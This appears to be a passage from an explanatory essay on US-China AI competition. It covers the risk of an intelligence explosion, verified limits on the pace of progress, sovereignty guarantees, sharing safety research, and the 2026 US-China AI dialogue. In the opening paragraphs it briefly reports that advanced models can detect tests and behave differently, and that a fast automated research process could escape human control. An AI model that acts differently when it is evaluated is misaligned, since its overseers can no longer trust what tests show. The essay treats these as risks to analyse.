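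This is partly reassuring, because OpenAI found the problem and accepted a delay. But it also shows that a leading company can still train a model it isn't willing to release, and a government in a race might have used the model anyway. Tests may also become less reliable. Rendall and colleagues point out that the most advanced models can often detect a test and sometimes behave differently as a result.

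A faster intelligence explosion would leave less room for mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made progress only ten times as fast, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. They think people who let such a process run at full speed would probably lose control of it, because safeguards for current models are unreliable and nobody can safely rehearse the later stages.

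Governments might accept that risk if they feared defeat more. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of more than one in ten.

### Ways to make waiting safer

The alternatives to a showdown work by giving the rival less to fear from waiting. In the formula above, they raise T or L.

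Shared benefits raise T only if the leader hands them over early. A promise to share the wealth after an industrial explosion is worth little, because by then the leader could break it. Chips and robot factories on the rival's territory would be much harder to take back. But they would also help the rival grow, which would reduce the leader's chance of outgrowing the rest of the world.

Two countries could slow the shift in the balance of power by agreeing to a verified maximum pace of progress instead of a complete halt. A six-month lead would then give a much smaller advantage, so the country behind would have less reason to attack. This is perhaps the best answer to the commitment problem, because it does not depend on how the leader would behave once dominant.

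Checking that both sides comply would be difficult. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, which would help inspectors. That looks doubtful now that the leading companies use similar chips to serve customers and to do research. Rendall and colleagues warn that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware, so limits based on counting chips would not work forever.

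Credible guarantees of sovereignty could reassure a rival that it would remain independent even if it became relatively poor. Davidson has proposed one such guarantee, a superintelligence that would refuse to attack other countries, but it is unproven. A rival's own nuclear forces are another, as long as they can survive a first strike. Anything that threatens those forces, such as a large missile defence, gives the rival more reason to act early.

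The leader could also share safety research without giving away much of its lead. During the Cold War, the US told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country benefits when a rival loses control of its AI, so Rendall and colleagues think both sides would have reason to share solutions. But some safety methods might also make AI more useful, so the leader would have to decide which ones it could publish without losing too much of its lead.

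### What the US and China have agreed

After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a regular dialogue on AI with China and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. If one side suspected the other of sabotage, a quick explanation through the channel might prevent retaliation for an accident.

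Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that no written statement included this agreement.

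None of these agreements limits how fast either country can develop AI or lets either inspect the other's data centres. They may reduce the risk of an accidental war, but they give China no new reason to believe it would be safe if the US pulled far ahead.

RAND's 2026 "Freedom of Action" strategy advises the US to keep its options open. This makes sense while nobody knows how much a lead would be worth, because the US could stay ahead, prepare for inspections and decide later whether to slow down. But dominance would be one of those options, and China would have to decide how to respond before it knew which one the US would choose.
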